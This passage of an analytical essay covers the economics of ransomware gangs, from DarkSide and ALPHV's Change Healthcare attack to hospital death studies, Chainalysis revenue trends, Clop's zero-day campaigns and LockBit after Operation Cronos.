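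On the same day as the XSS ban, DarkSide told its affiliates that it was closing. It said it had lost its website and payment servers, and that someone had moved its money, including money owed to affiliates, to an unknown address. It blamed pressure from the United States. An unnamed authority may have seized the servers, or the operators may have invented the seizure and kept the money. Mandiant could not confirm DarkSide's story, and other criminals suspected the operators of fraud, according to a copy of Mandiant's report on Vulners.

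The XSS forum then ruled on affiliates' claims against DarkSide. QuoIntelligence's *Has DarkSide Dug Its Own Grave With the Ransomware Attack* (2021) reports that the forum froze DarkSide's deposit of about 22 bitcoins and let unpaid affiliates claim from it. Some gave the administrators private evidence and had their claims accepted.

When DarkSide closed, its operators gave affiliates the decryption tools for companies that had not yet paid and told them they could contact those companies however they liked. An affiliate could therefore continue the extortion without sharing the ransom.

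The retreat had some effect. CrowdStrike's *Big Game Hunting TTPs Continue to Shift After DarkSide Pipeline Attack* reports that visible attacks on large organisations reached a high for the year by 7 May and then declined through early June. Flashpoint noted that the forum bans left operators with few places to advertise. But the forums still allowed links to gangs' leak sites, and Intel 471 (2021) described operators changing their rules as well as quitting. The company expected many of them to return under new names.

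DarkSide's operators apparently continued under new names. A service called BlackMatter appeared in July, and ALPHV followed in November as BlackMatter was closing. Cable and colleagues found that ransoms paid to all three had gone to some of the same destinations. As with Conti's successors, that overlap doesn't prove the same people were involved, but the close timing also points that way. BlackMatter's published rules banned attacks on pipelines and oil refineries, which suggests its operators had learned from Colonial.

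### What Russia tolerated

President Biden said he did not think the Russian government was behind the Colonial attack but believed the attackers lived in Russia, according to Vumetric's *DarkSide ransomware group suffers setbacks following Colonial Pipeline attack* (2021). Senator Rob Portman said at the June hearing that such criminals often had at least the "tacit acceptance" of the governments they operated under.

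Nobody has published the terms of this acceptance, but the gangs' behaviour gives a good idea of them. Like REvil, DarkSide left Russians alone. Its program checked a computer's language settings to avoid Russian organisations, according to an analysis by the security company Varonis that ICANNWiki cites. Another condition seems to have been that the gangs not cause the government serious diplomatic trouble. The XSS administrator's remark about geopolitics suggests that at least some criminals understood this.

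Biden tried to deter Russia from tolerating ransomware gangs. When he met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021, he gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, including energy and food, that he said should be off limits to attack. On 9 July, a week after the Kaseya attack, he told Putin by phone that he expected Russia to act against gangs on its territory, even if the state had not sponsored them. He also said the United States would take any necessary action to defend itself.

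For six months there was little public sign that Russia had acted. On 14 January 2022, its domestic security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of REvil at the request of the United States. It said it had seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. A senior American official said one of the men was responsible for the Colonial attack. If so, he had probably worked with both REvil and DarkSide, as affiliates often worked with more than one gang.

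The arrests showed that Russia could find these people when it wanted to, but its motive is less clear. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine and was in tense talks with the United States, so it may have meant the arrests to show what cooperation could bring, or what Washington would lose without it. The arrests came more than seven months after the Colonial attack, so it is hard to say how much they were due to American pressure over ransomware.

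Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, less than six weeks after the raids. In April a Russian security official said the United States had closed the channel for talks on cybersecurity. Russian courts convicted eight of the men, mainly for handling stolen payment-card data and malicious software rather than for extorting American companies. In October 2024 a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. The other four received five-year sentences in June 2025, but the court released them because of the time they had already served in custody.

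Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the Ukrainian affiliate charged with the Kaseya attack, at the border in October 2021. The United States could prosecute him because he had traveled to a country that was willing to extradite him. Poland did so, and in 2024 a US court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months.

In the earlier model, the Colonial attack raised *d*, the rate at which gangs lose capital. DarkSide lost its brand, its forum deposit and possibly its servers, and the affiliate lost most of the ransom. But the increase was uneven and did not last. Cable and colleagues cite Chainalysis estimates that total ransoms rose by about 9% in 2021, to $983 million, despite the summer's retreat. Ransoms fell to $567 million in 2022, then almost doubled the next year. Cable and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the war and partly to law enforcement. Daniil Shchukin, whom German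 police named in 2026 as REvil's leader, was not among the eight people Russia convicted, and the police believed he was still living in Russia.

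## Hospitals: from small ransoms to Change Healthcare and Synnovis

DarkSide barred its affiliates from attacking hospitals, and other gangs announced similar bans. Hospitals are tempting victims because they can't treat patients safely for long without their computers, but attacking one gives the police a reason to prioritize the gang responsible. Government Technology suggests that this is why the bans exist. However, according to ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA*, ransomware groups had disregarded their promises to spare healthcare.

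ALPHV, the ransomware service that probably succeeded DarkSide, publicly cancelled its ban on attacking hospitals in December 2023 in response to an FBI operation against it. Two months later, one of its affiliates attacked Change Healthcare, delaying prescriptions and medical payments across the United States. If the FBI operation provoked that attack, governments have a reason to leave some gangs alone.

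### From one hospital to a national health service

Hollywood Presbyterian, a Los Angeles hospital, paid a ransom of about $17,000 after an attack in February 2016, allegedly by the people behind the SamSam ransomware. In 2017, WannaCry disrupted parts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), though its attackers had not specifically targeted hospitals.

By 2020 some criminals were choosing hospitals deliberately. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites documents showing that TrickBot, the gang behind the Ryuk ransomware, planned to target healthcare during the COVID-19 pandemic. That autumn, attacks widely attributed to Ryuk hit Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain, and the University of Vermont Medical Center. Staff at Universal Health Services could not see patients' histories or X-rays. In Vermont the attack disabled chemotherapy equipment.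 A nurse there could compare the weeks that followed only to working in a burn unit after the Boston Marathon bombing. Neither organisation is known to have paid a ransom.

In May 2021, a week after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the Conti gang attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health service, and disrupted healthcare nationwide. Conti reportedly demanded about $20 million, but the government refused to pay, and the gang apparently earned nothing from the attack. Within a week of the attack, Conti gave Ireland a free decryption tool but still threatened to publish patients' data. Even with the tool, restoring the systems took about four months.

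### ALPHV drops its rule

On 19 December 2023 the FBI announced that it had infiltrated ALPHV, or BlackCat, which Krebs on Security (2023) describes as the world's second most prolific ransomware gang. The FBI had seized the gang's website and released a tool that hundreds of victims could use to recover their systems. By September 2023 ALPHV had collected more than $300 million from over 1,000 victims, according to an FBI figure in Daily Security Review's *FBI, CISA Issue Advisory on Targeted BlackCat Ransomware Attacks*.

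ALPHV briefly got its web address back and posted a reply, which appears in *ALPHV reacts to law enforcement action by allowing affiliates to attack hospitals* (2023). It said that, because of the FBI's actions, it was removing all but one of its rules. Affiliates could now attack hospitals and nuclear power plants, but still not targets in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries that includes Russia. The gang also raised affiliates' share of each ransom to 90% and said it would no longer give victims discounts.

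ALPHV presumably kept the rule about Russia for the same reason REvil and DarkSide did. The rule about hospitals was useful mainly for avoiding the attention of American police, which ALPHV already had. In terms of the earlier model, sparing hospitals no longer did much to lower *d*, the gang's yearly loss of capital.

The message may also have been meant to recruit affiliates. After the FBI's infiltration, they had good reason to worry that working with ALPHV would expose them. A larger share of each ransom and a wider choice of victims might persuade some to stay.

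### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. On 12 February 2024, eight weeks after ALPHV's message, criminals used a stolen login to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops. The portal didn't require a second proof of identity, according to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), which UnitedHealth's chief executive gave to Congress that May. The intruders moved through the network and copied data, and on 21 February they encrypted Change's systems.

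UnitedHealth didn't yet know how the attackers had got in, so it immediately disconnected Change's data centres. This contained the attack but added to the disruption, as Colonial's decision to stop its pipeline had. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small practices struggled to pay their staff.

By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. Payments recovered more slowly. Change normally handled about 6% of all payments in American healthcare, and on 1 May it was still at 86% of its usual level. By then UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals in early payments and interest-free loans. The American Hospital Association's *Lawmakers grill UHG CEO hearings following Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024) calls the attack the most significant in the history of American healthcare.

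On 1 March somebody sent about 350 bitcoins, worth roughly $22 million, to an address that researchers had already linked to ALPHV. Two days later an affiliate called Notchy complained on Ramp, a Russian-language criminal forum, that Change had paid and that ALPHV had kept all the money. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that Change would neither confirm nor deny this at the time. Witty told Congress in May that he had made the decision to pay, and Dark Reading's *UnitedHealth Congressional Testimony Reveals Rampant Security Fails* gives the amount as $22 million. That is about 1,300 times what Hollywood Presbyterian paid, although Change was a much larger business. The attack also reduced UnitedHealth's profits by $872 million, according to KFF Health News' *New Phase Of Change Healthcare Attack Begins As Hackers Leak Data*, so the ransom was a small part of the attack's cost.

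### The cheated affiliate and the second demand

ALPHV responded to Notchy's complaint by shutting down and blaming the American authorities. An FBI seizure notice appeared on its website, but Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft concluded from the page's code that the notice was fake. He thought the operators were carrying out an exit scam, in which a service keeps its partners' money and disappears. Ramp's administrators also concluded that ALPHV had cheated Notchy, and banned the group on 6 March, according to CyberScoop's *ALPHV steps up laundering of Change Healthcare ransom payments*.

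At the advertised rate of 90%, ALPHV owed Notchy about $19.8 million and could keep $2.2 million. To earn $22 million from their 10% cut, the operators would have needed affiliates to collect $220 million in ransoms, which would have taken about 16 months at ALPHV's average pace up to September 2023. If they expected the FBI to shut them down before then, cheating Notchy was more profitable, even though it destroyed their reputation.

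Reinvestment of earlier ransoms had little to do with the attack on Change Healthcare. It began with a stolen login, which might have cost very little, and the intruders are not known to have used expensive tools. Afterwards ALPHV's operators said they had found a buyer for their source code. They were apparently selling their capital, taking the ransom and leaving the business, at least under that name.

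Witty said his priority had been to protect people's personal information. But Notchy still had the stolen data, and he hadn't been paid. On 8 April a newer service called RansomHub offered four terabytes of Change's data for sale. It threatened to sell to the highest bidder unless Change paid a second ransom, but did not publicly state the amount, according to *Letter to CISA on Change Healthcare ransomware attack* (Office of Senator Cassidy, 2024). RansomHub then published a sample that included patients' hospital bills.

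*Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* found nothing in RansomHub's announcement to suggest a second break-in, though some people took it for one. SecurityWeek reports that RansomHub claimed former ALPHV affiliates were joining it, which would explain how it got the data. UnitedHealth has not publicly confirmed a second payment. An early estimate in Digital Health Insights (2024) was that the data concerned nearly one in three Americans.

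RansomHub's terms would have appealed to somebody in Notchy's position. According to Recorded Future (2024), its affiliates kept 90% of the ransoms they received and were expected to pay the operators the other 10%. If affiliates collected the money first, the operators could not steal it as ALPHV's operators had.

The case also showed why paying a ransom may not keep stolen data private. UnitedHealth's payment went to the operators, but only the affiliate could delete his copy of the data. A victim negotiating with a ransomware service usually can't tell how many people have the stolen data or whether they trust one another.

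### Whether the FBI provoked the attack

A federal advisory supports the idea that the FBI's operation made ALPHV more dangerous to hospitals. On 27 February 2024, the FBI, CISA and HHS updated *#StopRansomware* (2023), their advisory on the gang. ALPHV had leaked data from nearly 70 victims since mid-December, and more of them were in healthcare than in any other industry. The agencies call this a likely response to the gang's message. ThreatDown also describes ALPHV's focus on healthcare as relatively new.

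The advisory doesn't give the number of healthcare organisations among the 70, or their share before December. If the victims came from ten industries, healthcare could have been the most common with only eight victims. Leak sites also tend to leave out victims who pay quickly, so a change in who pays can look like a change in whom the gang attacks.

It is even less clear that the FBI's operation led to the attack on Change. Change was a claims and payments company, so an affiliate might have thought the old rules allowed an attack on it, just as DarkSide's affiliate had been free to attack a pipeline. The stolen login would still have worked if ALPHV had kept its ban, and an affiliate with access to such a valuable victim could also have taken that access to another ransomware service. The attacks on American hospitals in 2020 and on Ireland's health service in 2021 came well before the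 FBI's operation.

The operation probably contributed more to what happened after the ransom. It gave ALPHV's operators a reason to offer affiliates 90% of each ransom, which left the operators little to gain from staying honest, and it made their future income less certain. They cheated Notchy, which led to the second demand.

Leaving ALPHV alone would also have allowed harm. It had already extorted over 1,000 victims, and the FBI's tool helped others recover without paying. But the FBI took the gang's website and left its operators free to keep attacking. Arete's *ALPHV BlackCat disruption operations resume* (2024) counted over 20 new victims on the gang's leak site by 16 January. ALPHV also now had less to lose by attacking hospitals.

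### Synnovis and other shared suppliers

Thousands of healthcare providers depended on Change, though it was not itself a hospital. Synnovis, which runs laboratories for NHS hospitals and general practitioners in south-east London, had a similar role on a smaller scale. Qilin, a Russia-based gang, attacked Synnovis on 3 June 2024, and many general practitioners could no longer order blood tests. Qilin reportedly demanded $50 million, and Synnovis did not pay.

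The two hospital trusts worst affected by the Synnovis attack cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The Independent reports that hospitals delayed more than 1,000 cancer treatments and postponed more than 1,000 operations. The BBC also cites the Health Service Journal's count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, of which 170 harmed patients' care. The journal classed the harm as severe in one case, moderate in 14 and low in the rest.

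Qilin told the BBC it was sorry for the harm but was not to blame. It claimed the attack was revenge for Britain's part in a war it wouldn't name, which is hard to believe because it had demanded $50 million.

A similar attack in Romania in February 2024 did far less damage. The attackers got in through a software company whose program, Hippocrates, handled hospitals' admissions, test results and pharmacies. According to Business Today's *No screens, no systems*, the authorities disconnected more than 100 hospitals from the internet, and investigators found ransomware at 26 of them. The attackers demanded €160,000, or about €6,000 for each infected hospital. Romania refused to pay. Most hospitals had fairly recent backups and were working almost normally within five days, though they lost some data permanently. Officials reported no deaths or serious harm.

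Change Healthcare paid its attackers about 125 times what the attackers in Romania demanded, so the ransom depended heavily on who the victim was. But in both London and Romania, attackers reached many hospitals at once by breaking into a single supplier in each place. A gang doesn't need a large budget to do this if the supplier's defences are as weak as a small company's.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

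Hospitals and clinics suffered 445 ransomware attacks in 2025, according to a Comparitech count cited in AllMind's *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack*. Several attacks in 2026 closed large parts of regional health systems.

In February 2026 an attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center cut staff off from electronic records. The centre took all its computer systems offline as a precaution and closed all 35 of its clinics across the state. It cancelled chemotherapy appointments and planned operations but kept its hospitals and emergency departments open, according to KIOS's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026). The attackers contacted the centre, but Lyngaas (2026), in *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*, could not establish whether they demanded a ransom.

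An attack in April forced Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts to divert ambulances and work on paper, and its pharmacies couldn't fill prescriptions. Hughes reports in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* that a ransomware service called Anubis claimed responsibility. Anubis's software can overwrite files so that nobody can recover them, even with a decryption key. Overwriting the files destroys what the victim would pay to get back, so the feature is probably more useful as a threat.

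On 26 October the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only top-level trauma centre, cancelled surgeries and diverted ambulances. It reopened its hospitals that night and its clinics the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Incident Forces UNM Health to Cancel Surgeries, Divert Ambulance* reports that a new gang called BYOD claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines there, but the university had not confirmed that the incident involved ransomware. None of the three organisations had disclosed a demand or a payment when these reports appeared.

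### How many patients die

King's College Hospital said in 2025 that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the Synnovis attack. Its investigation identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. The Independent says that the patient died "as a result of" the wait, which goes further than the hospital's statement. Even when an investigation shows that an attack delayed a patient's care, it often can't show that the patient would otherwise have lived.

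An earlier case shows how uncertain such attributions can be. In September 2020 ransomware closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's university hospital, and an ambulance took a woman with an aortic aneurysm to another hospital 32 kilometres away. She died, and prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation (xoelrdgz, 2026, *when hospitals go dark*). Many people called hers the first death caused by ransomware, but prosecutors later concluded that they could not prove the delay had killed her.

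Statistical studies avoid this problem by comparing death rates in large groups, though they can't show which patients died because of an attack. Some of the first evidence came from a 2019 Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals. It found that more heart patients died in the months or years after a data breach, perhaps because new security measures slowed doctors down, according to Krebs on Security (2019). The breaches in such data include misplaced laptops, so the study provides little evidence about ransomware itself.

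McGlave and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota compiled a list of 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021, of which 74 affected a total of 163 hospitals. They matched the list to records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17–25%, depending on the department. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and revenue from outpatient scans by 44%. Patient numbers recovered within three weeks. The average hospital lost an estimated $1.5 million or so in revenue, not counting the cost of investigations and lawsuits. A gang that demands much more than this is probably relying on fear for patients or their data.

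To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients whom the same hospital had admitted and discharged in the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers also measured this gap at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. If the gap was larger at the attacked hospitals, the attack was probably the reason. They also ran the comparison against hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

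The paper's results changed between its first version and the version published in 2026. The table shows the extra deaths in percentage points, with the relative increase in brackets.

| Comparison hospitals | Working paper | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, different region | 0.77 (21%) | 1.27 (34%) |
| Attacked later | 1.2 (36%) | 1.40 (38%) |

By the published paper's lower estimate, an attack led to about 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients who were in hospital when it began, an increase of 1.27 percentage points. The 34% figure compares this increase with the average death rate of 3.74% among all patients in that comparison. Patients still in hospital on a given day are more likely to die than the average patient, so the increase over their own normal death rate was probably smaller than 34%. The first working-paper estimate was not quite statistically significant,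 but both published estimates are. The appendix to *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) implies a rough 95% range of 0.4 to 2.1 points for the 1.27-point estimate. An attack therefore probably does raise the death rate, but the effect could be about a third as large as the estimate or about two-thirds larger. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but makes it less certain.

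The working paper found larger increases in deaths during the 31 most severe attacks (1.3 to 1.9 points) and among Black patients (about 2.2 points), but no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died during attacks might therefore have died within days or weeks anyway.

Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom attacked hospitals could not treat. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those nearby hospitals, but their estimate for the closest ones is too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost a percentage point.

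The average could also hide serious harm to people who need treatment within minutes. AllMind's page summarises a study of the hospitals near one that criminals had attacked, where a cardiac arrest patient's odds of surviving without severe brain damage fell by nearly 90%. Few patients have a cardiac arrest near any one hospital in a few weeks, so chance may account for part of such a large fall. But the finding is compatible with the Medicare results, because most patients in a crowded hospital, unlike those in cardiac arrest, can safely wait a little longer.

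An estimate cited by xoelrdgz is that ransomware contributed to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. That range matches the working paper's two estimates if about 5,500 patients were in hospital when the attacks began. With the same number of patients, the published estimates would imply roughly 70 to 77 deaths. Even the higher range would leave out younger patients, people outside the United States and anyone who died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital.

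## LockBit, Clop and the fall in ransom revenue after 2023

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware gangs earned about 27% less in 2024 than in 2023, yet the attacks on Change Healthcare and Synnovis both came that year. In 2025 the gangs' income hardly changed, although they claimed 50% more victims. This suggests that gangs don't need growing ransoms to keep attacking.

### The yearly totals

Chainalysis revises its estimates upwards as it identifies more of the gangs' Bitcoin addresses, so its figure for the latest year usually rises later. The table compares first estimates with later ones.

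| Year | First estimate (edition) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | $220 million |
| 2020 | $350 million (2021) | $905 million |
| 2021 | – | $983 million |
| 2022 | about $457 million (2023) | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion (2024) | $1.23 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million (2025) | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million (2026) | likely to reach $900 million or more |

Cable and colleagues cite the later figures for 2019 to 2022, though one passage gives $983 million for 2020, which appears to be the 2021 figure. The first estimate for 2022 is calculated from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, which reports that Chainalysis later raised it by 24%.

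Ransom revenue fell in 2024 and probably changed little in 2025. The 8% fall reported for 2025 compares a 2024 figure that has had a year of revisions with a 2025 figure that has had none. The first estimates for 2024 and 2025 were almost the same, at $813 million and $820 million.

American financial records show the same fall. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports that banks and other financial companies must file about suspicious transactions. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) puts reported ransom payments at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024, a fall of a third. The number of incidents fell by only 2%, from 1,512 to 1,476. The payment totals include some payments that victims attempted but didn't complete.

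Blockchain totals miss any payment to an address that nobody has linked to a gang. Gomez and colleagues found that estimates of cybercrime income typically started from a single known address per group. Outsiders can't check Chainalysis's totals because it doesn't publish its ransom addresses or detailed methods. Any switch to Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transactions, was far too small to explain the fall, unless financial companies overlook most Monero payments. Only 2% of the payments reported to FinCEN used Monero, while 97% used Bitcoin.

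### More victims and fewer payers

Chainalysis put the payment rate at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing, before it dropped to 28.8% in 2025. In the earlier model, income is attacks × payment rate × average payment. If attacks rose by 50%, the payment rate fell by 55% and income fell by 8%, the average payment must have risen by about 36%.

The median payment rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,556. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes this to gangs focusing on larger victims. But the median can also rise when small victims stop paying, even if nobody pays more. Suppose five victims pay $5,000 each and four pay $60,000 each. The median is $5,000. If three of the small victims stop paying, the median jumps to $60,000, while the gangs' total revenue falls only from $265,000 to $250,000.

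Other evidence suggests gangs were moving towards smaller organisations. Corsin Camichel, founder of the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that he saw fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized companies. He thought attackers assumed smaller victims would pay faster. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026), victims with annual revenue of $50 million to $100 million were the largest group between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share with revenue above $100 million fell.

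The 50% rise in attacks is doubtful because the figure comes from leak sites, where gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid. If gangs attack 1,000 companies and 60% pay, they have 400 left to name. If only 30% pay, they have 700 left, so the count rises by 75% even though the number of attacks is the same.

Chainalysis's payment rates imply that the share of victims who refused to pay nearly doubled in 2025, from 36% to 71%. If gangs named every victim who refused, the number of victims named on leak sites should have nearly doubled too. It rose by only half, which would mean that attacks fell by about a quarter. This calculation shouldn't be taken literally, since gangs don't name everyone and the payment rates may themselves depend on leak-site counts, but it is unclear whether attacks became more frequent in 2025.

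The evidence for a rise in 2026 is better. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Over the same period, the payment rate barely changed among clients of Coveware, which helps victims respond to ransomware. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* put it at 23% in the third quarter of 2025, and Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) put it still below 25% a year later. A fall in the payment rate therefore can't explain much of the increase.

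False or old claims might explain some of the rise. Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 claimed attacks, though many victims have good reasons to say nothing. A gang called DeadLock published most of its victims' names in one batch in July, apparently from older attacks. Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites in 2025. But the number of such claims would have to have grown enormously to account for a 61% rise, so attacks probably did become more common.

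### Clop and the market for rare flaws

In 2023 a gang called Clop used a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day, to steal data from customers of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The theft affected between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations, directly or indirectly. Clop copied as much data as it could before anyone noticed, without encrypting anything, then demanded money from each organisation separately.

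According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Clop usually starts by buying a zero-day. The flaw it used in its first campaign of this kind, against the file-transfer company Accellion in 2021, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. But Coveware gives no seller or price for the MOVEit flaw, and it is unclear whether Clop bought or found it.

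Coveware also estimated how many victims paid in each campaign. The last column multiplies its figures.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | about 25% | at least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none seen | – |
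| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | hundreds | very low | – |

Coveware's payment rates come from its own cases, so they give only a rough estimate of how many victims paid. More victims may still have paid after MOVEit than after Accellion, because the MOVEit flaw affected many more organisations. Clop could make up for a low payment rate with a large number of victims.

Two of Clop's later failures can be explained without assuming that victims had become less willing to pay. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Clop had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. In the Oracle campaign, however, victims generally couldn't tell what had been taken and the data was often commercially sensitive, yet very few even opened negotiations. This makes it more likely that organisations had changed their minds about paying to keep stolen data from being published.

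Clop is probably the best example so far of a gang using ransom income to buy something that a poor gang couldn't afford. Coveware thinks the Accellion campaign earned tens of millions of dollars. If so, Clop could have bought another flaw at the same price with at most a few per cent of that money. A stolen password or rented ransomware costs far less.

But the purchase brought Clop more victims without making each attack more damaging. The MOVEit theft exposed a great deal of private data but did not shut down anyone's network. Later campaigns also earned less, so a gang that reinvested its profits in the same method would eventually have lost money. Clop nevertheless remained active, and Comparitech counted 48 claims by the gang in the third quarter of 2026, up from one in the second.

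### Operation Cronos and LockBit's returns

LockBit was the most widely deployed ransomware in the world in 2022, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025). Like REvil, it was a service whose affiliates carried out the attacks. The operators advertised a split of 80% for the affiliate and 20% for themselves. In FinCEN's data, LockBit received $252.4 million in payments between 2022 and 2024, second only to ALPHV's $395.3 million.

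In February 2024, Europol, the EU's judicial agency Eurojust and authorities from 12 countries seized LockBit's infrastructure and gained access to its internal systems in Operation Cronos. Several governments also sanctioned LockBit's operators and some affiliates. LockBit could replace its servers, but affiliates now had to worry that the police knew who they were, and victims had to worry that paying might be illegal.

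LockBit was running a service again within ten months of Operation Cronos, as a database that later leaked from the gang shows. The database covers 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 and lists affiliates, victims, negotiations and cryptocurrency wallets, so the leak again exposed details of LockBit's affiliates.

Accounts of LockBit's recovery in 2026 conflict. The security company Halcyon counted 102 claims by LockBit 5.0 in the second quarter, which ranked it fifth, and thought its activity was increasing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026). Help Net Security reports Check Point figures in which LockBit named fewer victims each quarter of 2026 and had left the top ten by the third. Either way, LockBit was far behind the leading gang, Qilin, which had 293 claims in Halcyon's count.

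Researchers suggest that many affiliates had joined other services after Cronos and saw no reason to return. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which police disrupt one service, its affiliates scatter, and surviving services recruit them. The number of active groups rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, fell to 71 in early 2026 and reached 117 by autumn.

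Policing could still explain much of the fall in revenue. ALPHV and LockBit together account for $648 million of the payments in FinCEN's data. If they collected nearly all of that before police disrupted them in December 2023 and February 2024, they were earning about $300 million a year. Reported payments fell by roughly $366 million in 2024, so the loss of both services would explain most of the fall if nobody had replaced them.

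But the number of incidents hardly changed, so other gangs replaced most of the attacks. They earned less from them, as the average payment per incident fell from about $728,000 to $497,000. Affiliates who moved to a new service may have found that victims didn't trust an unfamiliar name, or victims may have become less willing to pay any gang.

### Why fewer victims paid

Better backups are an obvious explanation, and Arete credits them along with software that detects intruders before they can finish an attack. But backups don't help a victim whose data has been stolen, and those victims are the least likely to pay. Among Coveware's clients, 19% of victims of data theft alone paid in the third quarter of 2025. The share fell to 15% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

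Victims of encryption may be almost as willing to pay as before. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered an attack, and found that 48% of those with encrypted data had paid, close to the average of the previous four years. If the payment rates stay at 48% for encryption victims and 15% for data-theft victims, and data theft grows from 20% of attacks to 60%, the overall payment rate falls from 41% to 28%. Part of the decline could therefore be due to gangs choosing data theft, which is easier than encryption but less likely to make victims pay.

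Victims also have more evidence that paying for silence doesn't work. Change Healthcare paid in 2024 and then received a second demand over the same data. In 2026 the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, but the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. In ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), a Coveware specialist described one victim who had paid eight times. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that leaked internal chats from another gang, the Silent Ransom Group, revealed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their attacks secret.

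Disclosure laws have also made a promise of silence less valuable, because a company that must tell regulators and customers about a theft can't avoid doing so by paying. In the earlier example, publication of customer records would cost a company $600,000, and the company saw a 50% chance that the criminals would stay silent, so their promise was worth $300,000. If $400,000 of the $600,000 arises as soon as the company notifies its customers, silence can save it at most $200,000, and the promise is worth at most $100,000.

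Governments could go further and ban ransom payments. Each payment helps the victim who makes it but encourages attacks on others, so victims as a group might benefit from a ban that an individual victim would want to break. A ban works best if gangs expect victims to obey it before they choose whom to attack. In 2026, the Berlin state government refused a gang's demand for 30 bitcoins, but the gang had already stolen its data and then published about 5.8 terabytes of it.

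A ban on ransom payments has serious drawbacks, though. A hospital that couldn't restore its systems might have to choose between breaking the law and endangering patients. Companies that paid secretly would also stop reporting attacks, and the police would lose information they need to trace the money. A ban limited to public bodies would be easier to enforce, but gangs could attack private companies instead.

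Controls on money laundering are a weaker explanation for the fall. Chainalysis counts a ransom when it reaches the gang's address, before anyone launders it. Stricter exchanges can stop a gang from spending its money, but they don't directly affect whether the victim pays. In the earlier model, they mainly raise *d*, the share of capital a gang loses, rather than lower *Y*, its income. They could reduce income later by driving some criminals out of the business.

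Distrust among criminals has had mixed effects. The founder of The Gentlemen apparently led one of Qilin's best affiliate teams until a dispute over an unpaid share, which he took to a criminal forum and lost. He then started his own service and offered affiliates 90% of each ransom, compared with the usual 70% to 80%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 The Gentlemen had 383 attacks to Qilin's 363, so the dispute had produced a second large gang without visibly weakening the first.

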